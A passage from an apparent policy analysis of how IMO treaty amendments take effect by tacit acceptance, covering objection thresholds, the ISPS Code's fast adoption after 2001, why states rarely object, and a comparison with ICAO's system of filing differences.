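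The number of Annex VI parties has been rising. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol of 1997 to amend the International Convention* lists 113, most recently Bahrain. ENGINE's *Qatar accedes to MARPOL Annex VI* (2026) reports that Qatar deposited its accession on 4 September 2026, effective three months later.

| Membership took effect | New party | Total | Objections needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2025 | Israel | 108 | 36 |
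| 27 February 2026 | Costa Rica | 109 | 37 |
| 1 March 2026 | Oman | 110 | 37 |
| 24 June 2026 | Lebanon | 111 | 37 |
| 26 September 2026 | Somalia | 112 | 38 |
| 23 October 2026 | Bahrain | 113 | 38 |
| 4 December 2026 | Qatar | 114 | 38 |

The number of parties can change while an amendment is waiting for acceptance. In April 2025 the Marine Environment Protection Committee adopted changes to a technical code on nitrogen oxides. IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-third session* gives 1 September 2026 as the deemed acceptance date. Annex VI had 108 parties at the start of the acceptance period and 111 at the end, so the number of objections needed to block the changes rose from 36 to 37. MARPOL's paragraph on objections doesn't specify the date on which parties are counted. If exactly 36 had objected by the end of 2025, governments could have argued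 over whether the later accessions undid the block.

Costa Rica is another awkward case because it joined MARPOL with a reservation to the amendment article. Under that reservation, substantive amendments take effect for Costa Rica only after it completes its own constitutional procedures, so its silence does not amount to accepting them. But a general reservation is not an objection to a particular amendment, so on a plain reading Costa Rica counts as a party but not as an objector.

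A state that expects to object gains by joining, since it adds one objection but raises the blocking number by only a third of an objection on average. Oman, Bahrain and Qatar, which all opposed the draft carbon price in April 2025, have since joined. Together they could add three objections, but they raised the blocking number by only one. The Daily Tribune's *Shura Approves Maritime Emissions Pact* reports that Bahrain's upper house was told that staying out would have left the country without a vote on decisions with an economic effect.

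### Half of the world's tonnage

The tonnage test compares the objectors' fleets with the whole world's merchant fleet, including ships from states outside the treaty. According to the Global Maritime Forum's *A guide to the IMO's Net-Zero Framework*, Annex VI parties have roughly 97 per cent of the world's tonnage. Objectors therefore need about 51.5 per cent of the parties' combined tonnage to reach half of the world total. Counting non-parties' ships makes an amendment slightly harder to block, although those states' governments have no say in it.

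A ship's tonnage counts toward its flag state's total, wherever the owner lives. Some territories have large registers but are not parties. Hong Kong's register is one of the world's five largest, and China has extended Annex VI to it, so its ships would presumably count with China's. Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and the Isle of Man would add to Britain's total in the same way.

Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register nearly half of the world's shipping. Their combined share is often given as 46.5 per cent, a figure cited by a campaigner in ENGINE's *The Week in Alt Fuels* (2026). *UNCTAD: The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World*, a summary of figures from the UN's trade and development agency, gives the same share for 1 January 2025. UNCTAD's newer data, in *Maritime and other transport* (2026), show the three with 1,115 million of the world's 2.5 billion deadweight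 tons on 1 January 2026, or about 45 per cent.

These percentages are shares of deadweight, the weight a ship can carry, including cargo, fuel and stores. The treaties use gross tonnage, which measures a ship's internal volume. Tankers and bulk carriers are built for heavy cargo and have a high deadweight for their size, whereas cruise ships enclose a lot of space but carry little weight. A state that registers mostly tankers therefore has a larger share of the world fleet in deadweight than in gross tonnage.

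The sum can be redone with figures from late 2025. allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Competitive Edge in Global Maritime Space* puts Liberia's register at almost 300 million gross tons, nearly 45 million more than Panama, its closest competitor. Lloyd's List gives the Marshall Islands almost 200 million.

| Register | Deadweight tons, January 2026 | Gross tons, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 million | About 300 million |
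| Panama | 350 million | About 255 million |
| Marshall Islands | 318 million | About 200 million |
| Together | 1,115 million | About 755 million |

If the world fleet is about 1.7 billion gross tons, the three have 44 per cent of it. They clearly have less than half, even without a precise world total. Their ships average 0.68 gross tons per deadweight ton. For the three to have half of the world's gross tonnage, all other ships would have to average about 0.55. That would be expected of a fleet made up almost entirely of tankers and bulk carriers, but the other ships also include most of the world's ferries and cruise ships.

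One more large register would probably be enough. Singapore ranks fourth, and UNCTAD's figures imply that it has at least 167 million deadweight tons. At the same ratio of volume to weight, that is about 113 million gross tons, which would bring the four to roughly 51 per cent. A year of uneven growth could remove that thin margin. China could probably take Singapore's place if Hong Kong's ships were added to its own.

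### Two ways to build a blocking coalition

Opponents trying to block an Annex VI amendment by the number of objecting states might start with the 16 that Argus Media lists as voting against the draft carbon price in April 2025. All IMO members could vote on that draft, but only Annex VI parties can object to an adopted amendment. Nine of the 16 were parties at the time. Oman, Bahrain and Qatar have since joined, bringing the number to 12, while Pakistan, Thailand, Venezuela and Yemen are still not parties.

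The opponents would need 26 more objections. Each party counts once, so these could come from states with hardly any shipping. Nine parties to Annex VI have no coast on the open sea, among them Mongolia, Switzerland and Slovakia. According to Argus, the original 16 had 7.6 per cent of the world's deadweight tonnage. If the 26 new objectors averaged 0.1 per cent each, 38 states with about a tenth of the world's shipping could block a rule.

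Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands and Singapore could block an amendment by tonnage on their own. All four are parties to Annex VI, and together they make up less than 4 per cent of its membership. The 12 opponents from the first coalition would add little to their tonnage, and by themselves would fall far short of half the world's total.

The tonnage test gives states with large ship registries a power they lack when the committee votes. Adoption requires two thirds of the parties present and voting, and each party has one vote. Four such states could lose the vote 110 to 4 and still block the amendment by objecting, if their combined tonnage meets the threshold.

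States that plan to block an amendment by headcount gain less by waiting until after the vote. If all 114 parties voted, 39 opponents could prevent adoption, only one more than the 38 needed to block the amendment afterwards. With 38 against, it would pass by 76 to 38, and the same 38 could then block it. Objecting after the vote matters more when many parties are absent or abstain. If 90 parties voted, an amendment could pass by 60 to 30. The 30 opponents would then need eight more objections, which could come from the 24 parties that cast no vote.

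### Why governments weighted the fleets

A shipping rule achieves little if the main fleets are exempt from it. Owners of ships bound by the rule would pay to comply while competing for the same cargo with exempt ships, so they would have a reason to change flags. The tonnage test stops an amendment from entering into force when objections alone would exempt half of the world's fleet. SOLAS applied the same test to its own entry into force. The UNECE agreement on vehicle regulations counts only states, but an AI treaty could follow the shipping example and weight states by computing power.

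The objection threshold does not guarantee that an amendment will bind most of the world fleet. If objectors held just under 50 per cent of world tonnage and non-parties held 3 per cent, an Annex VI amendment could still take effect, but it would bind only about 47 per cent of the fleet. That share could be smaller still if some parties declared that they would be bound only after giving express approval, because these declarations do not count towards the threshold.

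A more basic criticism is that registered tonnage is a poor guide to who owns ships. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands run open registries, which accept ships with foreign owners. According to UNCTAD, owners in Greece, China and Japan hold the most tonnage, together just over 1 billion deadweight tons, or about two fifths of the world total. A Greek-owned tanker under the Liberian flag counts towards Liberia's tonnage rather than Greece's. An objection from the Marshall Islands, which has some 40,000 people, therefore counts for about an eighth of the world's shipping.

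Governments disagreed early in IMCO's history about whose ships count. Its founding convention reserved at least eight seats on the Maritime Safety Committee for the "largest ship-owning nations". In 1959 the Assembly left out Liberia and Panama, then third and eighth in the world by registered tonnage. The International Court of Justice advised in 1960, by nine votes to five, that registered tonnage was the proper test and that the Assembly had not followed the convention.

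Defenders of the present system can answer that an open registry is a business and cannot use its weight freely, because its customers are shipowners who need their ships to pass inspection in foreign ports. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) attributes the growth of the largest registries to compliance, predictable pricing and a place on port inspectors' "white lists" of flags with good records. Shipowners also track these records through their trade association, the International Chamber of Shipping, which grades flags on 19 criteria, including port inspections and the ratification of major conventions. Container News' *ICS releases 2025–2026 Flag State Performance Table* reports that none of the ten largest registries had more than one negative mark.

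A registry that objected to a SOLAS amendment would put its customers at risk, because other parties need not recognise its certificates on the matters covered. Panama has already accepted some loss of business to protect its reputation. Lloyd's List reports that Panama's fleet shrank by 1.9 per cent as it set age limits and removed ships in the "shadow fleet", which carries sanctioned oil.

This answer is convincing when owners and port states both want a rule. It is weaker when a rule is expensive and owners don't want it, because a registry that follows its customers' wishes then has a commercial reason to object. Some owners also change flags to escape regulation, and the summary of UNCTAD's figures links a surge in "flag-hopping" to sanctions and tighter rules. A registry's dependence on its customers also doesn't give the governments of Greece or Japan any control over the weight of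 ships their citizens own. ENGINE reports that Liberia and Panama backed the draft carbon price in 2025 and later joined proposals for major revisions.

### Has anyone ever blocked an amendment?

No SOLAS or MARPOL amendment is known to have failed because objections reached either threshold. An amendment opposed by enough states to meet the headcount threshold would rarely pass the adoption vote. That vote does not screen out amendments opposed by states with enough tonnage to block them, so the large registries have either supported what the committees adopted or chosen not to use their power. They can also seek changes while the committee is still negotiating the text, at no risk to their ships in port.

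The carbon price has not yet tested either threshold, because there is no adopted amendment to object to. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that the committee's session ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote to adopt the carbon price.

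## How fast the procedure can go: ship security after 11 September 2001

New anti-terrorism rules became binding on ships and ports under SOLAS on 1 July 2004, less than three years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The central part of these rules is the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code (ISPS Code). UN News' *Strict new UN-sponsored maritime anti-terrorism measures come into force* (2004) describes the measures as the first internationally agreed regulatory framework on maritime security. Governments had to write most of the Code from scratch and wanted it in force as soon as possible, so it is a good test of how fast tacit acceptance can work.

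### From the attacks to the deadline

On 20 November 2001, ten weeks after the attacks, the IMO Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution that the Secretary-General had proposed. The Assembly told three committees to review the existing rules as a high priority and take prompt action. IMO's *Review of Measures and Procedures to Prevent Acts of Terrorism* (2002) reproduces the resolution.

Before its session ended on 29 November, the Assembly also agreed to call a conference of SOLAS parties for December 2002. According to the IMO's *Prevention and Suppression of Acts of Terrorism Against Shipping* (2001), a 1994 conference had resolved that only a conference should amend chapter XI, where the new rules were likely to go. Delegates also thought that a conference would show how seriously the IMO took the subject.

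A working group started drafting on 11 February 2002. By late May the Maritime Safety Committee had a draft of the binding text. IMO records, however, that disputed passages were still in square brackets and that the group had run out of time to consider the accompanying guidance. The group met again for a week in September. The conference opened on 9 December, with 109 parties present, and adopted the amendments on 12 December. Its resolution, in IMO's *Consideration and Adoption of Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety* (2002), set 1 January 2004 as the deemed acceptance date and 1 July 2004 as the date of entry into force.

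| Interval | Days | What took up the time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September to 20 November 2001 | 70 | Deciding to act |
| 20 November 2001 to 12 December 2002 | 387 | Drafting and negotiating |
| 12 December 2002 to 1 January 2004 | 385 | Waiting period for objections |
| 1 January to 1 July 2004 | 182 | Fixed period before entry into force |

The whole process took 1,024 days. Governments spent 457 of them agreeing on a text, and the procedure in the amendment clause took the other 567, or 55 per cent. The conference had already shortened the waiting period from the usual two years to almost the one-year minimum. With the minimum period, the rules would have entered into force in mid-June 2004, less than three weeks earlier.

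### What the Code required

The Code applies to passenger ships, cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage and mobile drilling rigs on international voyages, and to the port facilities that serve them. Part A is mandatory and Part B gives guidance on how to comply with it.

Each shipping company had to appoint one security officer for itself and one for each ship. The company officer arranged an assessment of the ship's weak points and a written security plan, which the flag state or a body acting for it had to approve. After checking that the ship complied, the flag state issued an International Ship Security Certificate. Ships also needed an alarm that silently alerted the authorities ashore, most of them by 2004 and the rest by 2006.

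The government, or a body it authorises, first assesses each port facility, identifying what an attacker might target and how well the facility protects it. Facilities that need a security plan then appoint a security officer, who writes the plan and submits it to the government for approval. Governments also set the security level for their ships and ports, from 1 (normal) to 3 (an incident is probable or imminent). If a port is at a higher level than a visiting ship, the ship must raise its level to match.

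These duties were of a new kind for a treaty on ship safety. Governments that had joined SOLAS for its rules on lifeboats and fire protection now had to ensure there were access controls and guards on land. The Code covered only the part of the port that deals directly with ships. The IMO and the International Labour Organization (ILO) covered the wider port area in a separate code of practice.

### How a new subject came under the silence rule

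In November 2001 the IMO's secretariat advised that security plans would fit only in chapter XI of SOLAS, which contained "special measures to enhance maritime safety". The conference renumbered that chapter as XI-1 and added chapter XI-2 on security. It adopted the Code as a separate document, by a second resolution, and chapter XI-2 makes Part A of the Code binding.

This worked because only amendments to chapter I of the SOLAS annex need explicit acceptance, so a new chapter goes through the same procedure as a correction to an equipment list.

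Under Chapter XI-2, amendments to Part A of the Code go through tacit acceptance under Article VIII, while the Maritime Safety Committee can amend Part B under its ordinary rules of procedure. By not objecting to the chapter, parties therefore accepted both a new subject and the use of tacit acceptance for later changes to it.

### How many ships and ports were ready

The IMO collected figures from governments as the deadline approached. The table's figures for May come from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC); those for 11 June from Marine Link's *IMO Provides ISPS Code implementation Status* (2004); those for the eve of the deadline from the business news site Zawya (2004); those for 1 July from Marine Link (2004); and those for December from the Singapore research school RSIS (2004).

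| Date in 2004 | Ships with a security certificate | Port facilities with an approved plan |
|---|---|---|
| May | About 9% of 20,722 | 5.4% of 5,578 |
| 11 June | 23% of 21,347 | 11% of 6,114 |
| Eve of the deadline | 53% of 22,539 | Not given |
| 1 July | 56% | 69% |
| Latest figures in early December | 90% | 89.5% of over 9,000 |

The two columns measure different things. A ship's certificate means that someone has checked the ship as well as its plan, whereas the port figure counts only plans that a government has approved.

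On 1 July the IMO's Secretary-General, Efthimios Mitropoulos, also gave a higher figure for ships, saying that more than 86 per cent had approved plans. On the eve of the deadline, governments had received 19,377 plans for 22,539 ships, which is also 86 per cent. His figure may therefore include plans that had been submitted but not yet approved. The share of ships with certificates is a safer measure of readiness.

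These percentages cover only the governments that replied. More than a hundred parties had attended the conference, but only 38 governments had replied by 11 June and, according to Maritime Reporter's *Maritime Security Compliance 2004* (2004), 45 by 25 June. Governments that had done little had less reason to reply, so the early figures probably overstate worldwide readiness. The number of declared port facilities also kept growing and reached 10,652 by October 2006.

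The share of ports with approved plans rose from 11 to 69 per cent in under three weeks. New replies from governments may explain some of the increase, but the speed raises doubts about how carefully officials read the plans. Before the deadline, IMO had warned that bottlenecks might lead to hasty approvals and to certificates issued "without proper verification". In a January 2008 background paper, IMO was still concerned by reports that some governments had not put all the rules into effect and that others had relaxed enforcement.

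### Why it went so fast

Tacit acceptance alone cannot explain the speed. SOLAS already had a tacit acceptance clause in October 1985, when hijackers seized the Italian cruise ship *Achille Lauro*, but the IMO responded with recommendations on passenger security and, in 1988, a separate convention on crimes against shipping. Governments did not use the clause to make security plans compulsory until after the 2001 attacks.

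Political pressure alone would not have produced the same result. The attacks also led governments to revise the 1988 convention, and the United States led the drafting. But governments adopted the new protocols only in October 2005, more than a year after the ISPS Code took effect, and the protocols bind only the states that join them. The comparison is imperfect because the protocols created new crimes and powers to board foreign ships, which were harder to agree on than security plans.

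American pressure mattered most during the drafting. The United States proposed the February 2002 working group and paid the IMO's costs for the meeting, including interpretation. Marine Link's *U.S. Submits to IMO re Maritime Security* (2002) summarises the measures the United States had submitted in January. They included security plans for ships and ports, security officers, and an earlier deadline for fitting ships with automatic identification systems, which broadcast a ship's identity and position. All of these reached the final text in some form. The IMO also set up more working groups than its guidelines allowed, and delegates agreed that these exceptional steps should not set a precedent.

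Congress was working on its own port security law, which it passed in November 2002, shortly before the conference. That August, Maritime Reporter (2002) warned that the bill as it then stood would require more for some voyages to the United States than a plan that met international standards and had the flag state's approval. The United States had done the same with oil spill response plans under a 1990 law, so the threat was credible. Governments that disliked the American proposals had to compare them with the rules the United States might impose alone, and an international code at least gave them a say. The United States still went further than the Code by making Part B mandatory as well, according to the insurer ITIC.

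Once the text was settled, the threat of lost trade did more to bring ships and ports into compliance. Under chapter XI-2, a port state can delay, detain or expel a ship, and can refuse it entry because of security problems at a port it visited earlier. In 2004 IMO warned that compliant ships might be unable to call at ports that lacked approved security plans. A government could free itself from the legal duty by objecting, but shipowners could still avoid its ports.

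### The cost to smaller and poorer ports

Ports had less than the full 18 months between adoption and entry into force to prepare. Each needed its government to arrange a security assessment before it could finish its plan. The IMO did not publish its model courses for security officers until September 2003, ten months before the deadline, and the Maritime Safety Committee did not adopt its interim guidance on controlling ships in port until May 2004.

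The best figures on cost come from UNCTAD's *Maritime Security* (2007), based on replies from 55 ports in 28 countries. It divided the ports that reported costs into two halves by size.

| Average cost | Larger ports | Smaller ports |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cost per port facility | $181,000 | $386,000 |
| Annual cost per port facility | $81,000 | $128,000 |
| Annual cost as a share of revenue | 1% | 3% |

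A small port has less cargo to spread the cost of a fence or camera system over, and it may have had less security to begin with. One small port described itself as "burdened both physically and financially". Small ports are not always poor, but most of the ports from developing regions in the survey were small or medium-sized. About a third of all the ports had received or expected public money, and these were mainly in developed countries. UNCTAD notes that none of the ports relying on public funding alone were in Africa or Oceania. Several African governments asked for international help.

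Mitropoulos replied for the IMO on the day of the deadline that governments and industry had understood from the outset that time would be very limited, and he promised further technical assistance. The Assembly had already agreed to add £1.5 million to the IMO's aid programme for developing countries, which held workshops around the world from 2002. That sum could pay for training and advice, but at about $1.50 to the pound it would have covered the initial costs of only about six facilities at the smaller ports in UNCTAD's survey.

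Defenders of the Code can also argue that its cost was modest and that it had side benefits. UNCTAD estimated that ports worldwide spent $1.1 billion to $2.3 billion at first, about 1 per cent of international sea freight payments, and $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion a year afterwards, about 0.5 per cent. Of the ports surveyed, 64 per cent judged the overall effect positive and 62 per cent reported less theft. One small port in a developing region said that failing to comply would have been worse, because the Code brought in more ships.

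This is a good case for having the Code, but it does not address the complaint about how the costs were distributed. The survey also probably missed many of the ports that had the most difficulty, since 62 per cent of those that replied were in developed regions and 93 per cent reported full compliance.

### The eighteen-month floor

The tacit acceptance clause removed the wait for ratifications, which had kept the amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS from ever taking effect. But it also kept the new rules from binding anyone until about 18 months after adoption, even though the parties agreed the matter was urgent.

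The conference could have tried to shorten the usual periods, since a conference, unlike a committee, may depart from them, but it chose to keep them.

An earlier deadline might not have made ships and ports safer sooner. Fewer than a quarter of the ships in the IMO's survey had certificates on 11 June 2004, almost exactly 18 months after adoption. But so many approvals came in the last three weeks that an earlier deadline might have brought the rush forward.

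Governments could act before the deadline. The conference passed a resolution encouraging them to apply the measures early, and any government could tighten security in its own ports under national law. But the ordinary SOLAS procedure is too slow for a danger that needs a binding international rule within a year, even if the text is ready on the first day.

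## How often states object to IMO amendments, and why so seldom

Governments rarely object to IMO amendments. An amendment to SOLAS or MARPOL usually enters into force with no objections or only a handful, although more than a hundred parties could have objected. For example, any party to SOLAS could have refused the 2004 security rules by objecting to them.

An exact rate is harder to give because it depends on what is counted. IMO (2021) explains that the organisation or its Secretary-General is the depositary for its treaties, tells governments about each notice it receives, and compiles the notices by treaty. A rate drawn from that list could be the share of amendments that drew at least one objection, or the share of all opportunities to object that governments used.

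The share of amendments that draw an objection can be much higher than the share of chances to object that parties use. In April 2014 the Marine Environment Protection Committee adopted an amendment to MARPOL's Annex VI that made the III Code compulsory. The Code sets out what governments must do to carry out IMO treaties, and the IMO audits them against it. According to the University of Oregon's *Amendments to the Protocol Adopting Annex VI*, the depositary had received one objection by the deemed acceptance date of 1 July 2015. Annex VI had about 80 parties at the time, so just over 1 per cent of them objected. If only one state had objected to each of ten such amendments, every amendment would have drawn an objection, but the parties would have used only about 1 per cent of their chances to object.

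The second measure better indicates what share of the membership a rule does not bind. Neither measure accounts for fleet size, so an objection from Liberia would count the same as one from Mongolia.

### Delays, conditions and refusals

The 2015 objection came from Finland. On 26 May, five weeks before the deadline, its embassy wrote to the IMO that Finland was obliged to object "due to national procedural requirements". The letter did not criticise the amendment. Finland's constitution requires parliament to approve international obligations that contain legislative provisions. Parliament had evidently not finished, even though the committee had allowed almost 15 months for objections, about five more than MARPOL's minimum.

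Finland has used objections to gain time, withdrawing them once its domestic procedure is complete, and Norway has sometimes done the same. These objections still count towards the blocking threshold, so if about 26 other governments had objected for the same reason in 2015, they would have blocked an amendment that none of them opposed.

MARPOL's express approval declaration avoids this problem, because it keeps a party out of an amendment without helping to block it. The United States, Canada, Brazil and Estonia have all made such declarations. They are hard to classify because a declaration is only a delay if the government approves the amendment a year later, but has the same effect as a refusal if the government never does. The number of opt-outs from an amendment therefore depends on the date of the count.

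Outright refusals are the rarest kind of notice, and the clearest examples come from treaties other than SOLAS and MARPOL. In May 2004 the Maritime Safety Committee adopted amendments to the 1979 convention on search and rescue at sea. The amendments gave the party that coordinates rescues in a region the primary responsibility for seeing that people rescued there reach a place of safety. Malta, a small island state with a very large rescue region in the central Mediterranean, objected. It has argued that rescuers should take people to the nearest safe port, which for many rescues in its region is on the Italian island of Lampedusa. Italy accepted the amendments, and in April 2009 the two governments argued for several days over who should take in the migrants aboard the *Pinar E*, a Turkish cargo ship that had rescued them in Malta's region.

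In November 1993, the parties to the London Convention of 1972, for which the IMO provides the secretariat, banned the dumping of radioactive waste at sea. A few weeks earlier, Russia had dumped liquid waste from its navy in the Sea of Japan. Parties have 100 days to declare that they cannot accept a change to the convention's annexes, but no number of declarations can block the change for the other parties. Russia made its declaration just before the deadline, and the ban took effect for everyone else in February 1994. Russia had too little capacity to treat the waste on land. Japan and other countries helped pay for treatment plants, and Russia accepted the ban in 2005.

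Tunisia also refused an amendment on its merits in 1993, again under another IMO convention.

### Costa Rica's reservation

Costa Rica went further than any of these states when it joined MARPOL in November 2025. Under its reservation, which repeats an earlier position, no substantive amendment takes effect for Costa Rica until its legislature approves it.

Costa Rica could get almost the same result by declaring, for each amendment, that it will be bound only if it expressly approves. But officials would have to notice every amendment and send a letter in time. With the reservation, Costa Rica is not bound by an amendment if officials do nothing.

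This makes little difference to world shipping while only one state with a small fleet does it, but the effect would be much greater if other governments followed. Annex VI has 114 parties, and 38 objections block an amendment. The table is based on the assumption that states with a reservation like Costa Rica's count as parties but do not send separate objections.

| Parties with the reservation | Parties that silence can bind | Share of those parties needed to block an amendment |
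|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 34% |
| 20 | 94 | 40% |
| 40 | 74 | 51% |
| 60 | 54 | 70% |
| 80 | 34 | They cannot block it by number |

Amendments would still enter into force on schedule, but each would bind fewer states at first. The remaining parties would also find it harder to block an amendment, because the states with reservations would still count in the total number of parties. With 80 reservations, an amendment could enter into force even if all 34 other parties objected, unless those 34 had half of the world's tonnage. Such an amendment would bind no state until a legislature approved it.

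Each state would become bound when its own legislature acted, regardless of what other states did, unlike under the old procedure for SOLAS 1960. This would be close to the Vienna Convention's default rule.

Other parties can do little about such a reservation. They can object to it under the Vienna Convention, which, as Marciniak points out, is a different legal act from objecting to an amendment. But if Norway objected to Costa Rica's reservation without refusing to have treaty relations with it, the part of MARPOL that the reservation concerns would not apply between the two countries, to the extent of the reservation. Silence on an amendment would still not bind Costa Rica. Norway could instead argue that the reservation is invalid because it defeats the purpose of the treaty, but this would be hard to argue, since MARPOL itself allows a party to insist on express approval for any annex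 amendment.

Costa Rica has a reasonable argument. A legislature that approved MARPOL in 2025 could not know what the annexes would contain in 2035, and some later amendments may be expensive. But tacit acceptance works only if most states are willing to give up a legislative vote on each amendment.

### How a government decides to stay silent

Congress has exempted some amendments to MARPOL from a Senate vote. Under the U.S. Code's *MARPOL Protocol; proposed amendments*, the President may accept an amendment only with the advice and consent of the Senate, which requires two thirds of the senators present. But for amendments to Annexes I, II, V and VI, their appendices, and the protocol on reporting incidents, the Secretary of State may take "appropriate action" without going to the Senate.

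The Secretary of State must first consult the department that runs the Coast Guard, now Homeland Security, or the head of the Environmental Protection Agency. At least 30 days before the objection period ends, the official consulted must advise what action would be appropriate. The objection period for the North-East Atlantic emission control area ends on 1 March 2027, so the advice is due by 30 January. The Secretary of State may then declare that the United States does not accept the amendment, or let the period end without objecting.

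Congress passed this law in 1980 and amended it in 1987 and 2008, as the United States prepared to join Annexes V and VI respectively. The exception does not mention Annex III, on harmful substances in packages, or Annex IV, on sewage. On a plain reading, an amendment to Annex III would therefore need the Senate's consent before the United States could formally accept it, although under MARPOL itself it would be enough for the United States not to object.

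In the United States, neither silence nor an objection requires a vote in Congress under this procedure. Silence is politically easier, because an objection needs a decision by the Secretary of State that other governments will see. But American silence should at least follow a review by an agency that knows the subject. Other governments cannot tell from the IMO's records whether a silent state has done such a review.

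Countries that give parliament a larger role have to decide which amendments are important enough to send to it. Marciniak warns against relying on the word "technical", because a standard for the construction or equipment of ships can cost money or deal with matters that Polish law reserves for statute. Setting such standards is also often the main purpose of the convention. Poland's procedure depends on what an amendment does, so a change to a technical annex may still need parliament's consent.

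When an amendment affects EU law, the Council of the EU usually settles a common position before the IMO committee votes. This makes it difficult for any of the 27 member states to object later on the merits, although Finland's letter shows that a member can still object for procedural reasons.

### Why most governments do not object

Diplomats tend to attribute the lack of objections to the work done before adoption. Committees work on a text for months or years, drop what large groups of states cannot accept, and usually adopt the result by consensus. The small number of refusals on the merits under SOLAS and MARPOL fits this explanation, as does Finland's objection, which concerned the timetable rather than the content.

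But negotiation cannot explain why states that were absent from the talks do not object. About 50 SOLAS parties, for example, were absent in June 2013 when the expanded Maritime Safety Committee unanimously adopted amendments. Some may have followed the drafting from a distance or trusted their neighbours to speak for them, and others probably had no view.

Governments have another reason to accept a rule because shipowners need to use foreign ports, where an objection by the flag state may not protect their ships. If this reason influences their decisions, objections should be more common when an amendment puts duties on governments without changing the requirements for ships' equipment or certificates. The cases above fit that pattern. Finland objected to an amendment about audits of governments, Malta to one about where rescued people should land, and Russia to a ban that affected its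 own navy's waste. A port inspector could not have detained a merchant ship over any of these amendments. But three cases are too few to confirm the explanation, and all three governments also had strong reasons of their own to object.

A third explanation is that governments, like individuals, tend to stay with the default. The American law professor Jean Galbraith tested this in *Treaty Options* (2013), using treaty clauses that let states choose whether the International Court of Justice may hear disputes about the treaty. About 5 per cent of states accepted the court's jurisdiction when they had to opt in, compared with about 80 per cent when they had to opt out to avoid it. Either choice takes little more than a short statement, so a government with a firm view should reach the same result under both kinds of clause. Galbraith concludes that how a treaty presents a choice affects what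 states choose.

This comparison is weakened by the fact that negotiators do not assign clauses at random. They may choose an opt-in clause when they already expect many states to refuse the court, so some of the gap may reflect opposition that predates the clause. It would take a great deal of such opposition to explain the difference between 5 and 80 per cent.

The IMO's history supports a default effect. Too few governments accepted the amendments to SOLAS 1960 for them to enter into force, and only about a fifth of the IMO's members have accepted the 2021 amendments that would enlarge its Council. Many governments thus fail to send a letter even when they want a change, so they probably don't send one every time they dislike a change. Acceptances are missing partly because they may first need a vote in parliament.

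Defaults cannot fully explain why states so seldom object to IMO amendments either, because governments do object under similar clauses when they have enough to gain. In fisheries, states object to catch limits fairly often because an objection can let their fleets catch more fish.

The last explanation is a shortage of staff. Someone has to read the amendment, consult other ministries, work out what it would cost and notify the IMO before the deadline. A government without maritime lawyers may miss an amendment that it would have opposed. If this happens often, objections should come mainly from states with capable administrations, and most of them do. Finland, Norway, the United States and Canada have all objected, as has Estonia, which is small but well organised. Tunisia and Brazil have also objected, so the practice is not confined to rich countries. Costa Rica's reservation suits a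 government that does not want to keep track of objection deadlines.

These explanations apply to different states. Bargaining before adoption probably does the most to prevent objections from governments that attend and care about the outcome. Inertia and a lack of staff better explain why governments that stay away don't object. Foreign ports matter most to states with large registers, whose objections could do the most damage to a rule. A low rate of objections is therefore weak evidence that all the silent governments support an amendment.

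### Silence without implementation

A state's failure to object to an amendment is weak evidence that the state applies it. A government that does not object is bound under international law, but in many countries a shipowner has no new duty until parliament or a ministry changes national law. Officials then have to train surveyors, update certificates and check ships.

The III Code, the subject of Finland's objection, requires a government to be able to implement and enforce an amendment through national law when the amendment enters into force for that state. The government must also have enough people with maritime expertise to help write the legislation. Since 2016 the IMO has audited its members against the Code about every seven years. Before then, the audits were voluntary.

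The IMO's summaries of these audits have repeatedly reported that some governments had not put amendments into national law on time. The listed causes include too few trained staff, no system for tracking new amendments, and poor coordination between ministries. The same weaknesses would make it hard for a government to object in time, so a state can miss the deadline for objecting to an amendment and then fail to implement it without deciding to do either.

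Rich countries also fall behind. In Britain, a House of Lords committee criticised the Department for Transport for a backlog of overdue regulations needed to carry out international maritime rules. Parliament had already provided a partial remedy in 2015 by allowing ministers to write regulations that refer to an IMO text as amended from time to time. Under such a regulation, a tacitly accepted amendment becomes British law when it enters into force for Britain. No new regulation is needed, so members of parliament may never debate the change.

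Failures of this kind are harder for other states to deal with than objections. Every other party knew from Finland's letter that the amendment would not bind Finland for the time being. A government that neither objects nor implements an amendment gives no such notice, and the IMO's treaty records list it among the states bound. Other governments may learn of the failure only when auditors visit or one of its ships fails an inspection abroad.

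## Filing differences and rejecting amendments in aviation and health

The main aviation and health treaties also treat silence as acceptance, but their opt-out rules differ from the IMO's. In aviation, a state can depart from part of a standard, even years after it took effect. In health, a state can reject an amendment or accept it with a reservation, but no number of rejections will block it for other states.

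### How aviation standards take effect

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, has 193 member states. ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) reprints the agency's founding treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention. Under Article 37, states agree to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable, and ICAO adopts standards on matters such as pilots' licences, airworthiness and air traffic control.

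Article 54(l) gives this task to the ICAO Council, which labels the standards as annexes to the Convention "for convenience". They are therefore not part of the treaty in the way the SOLAS annex is. The ICAO Assembly elects the Council's 36 members for three-year terms, according to an EU paper published by the Austrian Parliament.

Under Article 90, the Council adopts or amends an annex by a two-thirds vote, or 24 members. The 157 member states not on the Council can comment on drafts but cannot vote. The Council then sends the adopted text to every member state. The text becomes effective after three months, or longer if the Council so decides, unless a majority of member states, currently 97, register their disapproval first. This threshold is much higher than the IMO's.

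No annex or amendment is known to have failed in this way. A government that dislikes a standard has little reason to look for 96 allies, because it can depart from the standard on its own.

### What a difference is

A difference is a gap between a state's own rules or practice and an ICAO standard. Article 38 allows a difference if a state finds full compliance impracticable or "deems it necessary" to have a different rule. The state needs no approval, but it must notify ICAO immediately, and ICAO must tell all other states. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that does not change its own rules to match has 60 days from the amendment's adoption to give notice or say what it plans to do.

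Blocking a standard and opting out of it are therefore separate acts. The letter announcing an amendment comes with one form for disapproval and another for compliance or differences (Thaker 2018, *Implementation of Annex 9*, a presentation by an ICAO official). Finland's 2015 objection at the IMO counted towards blocking the amendment, but filing a difference in aviation does not.

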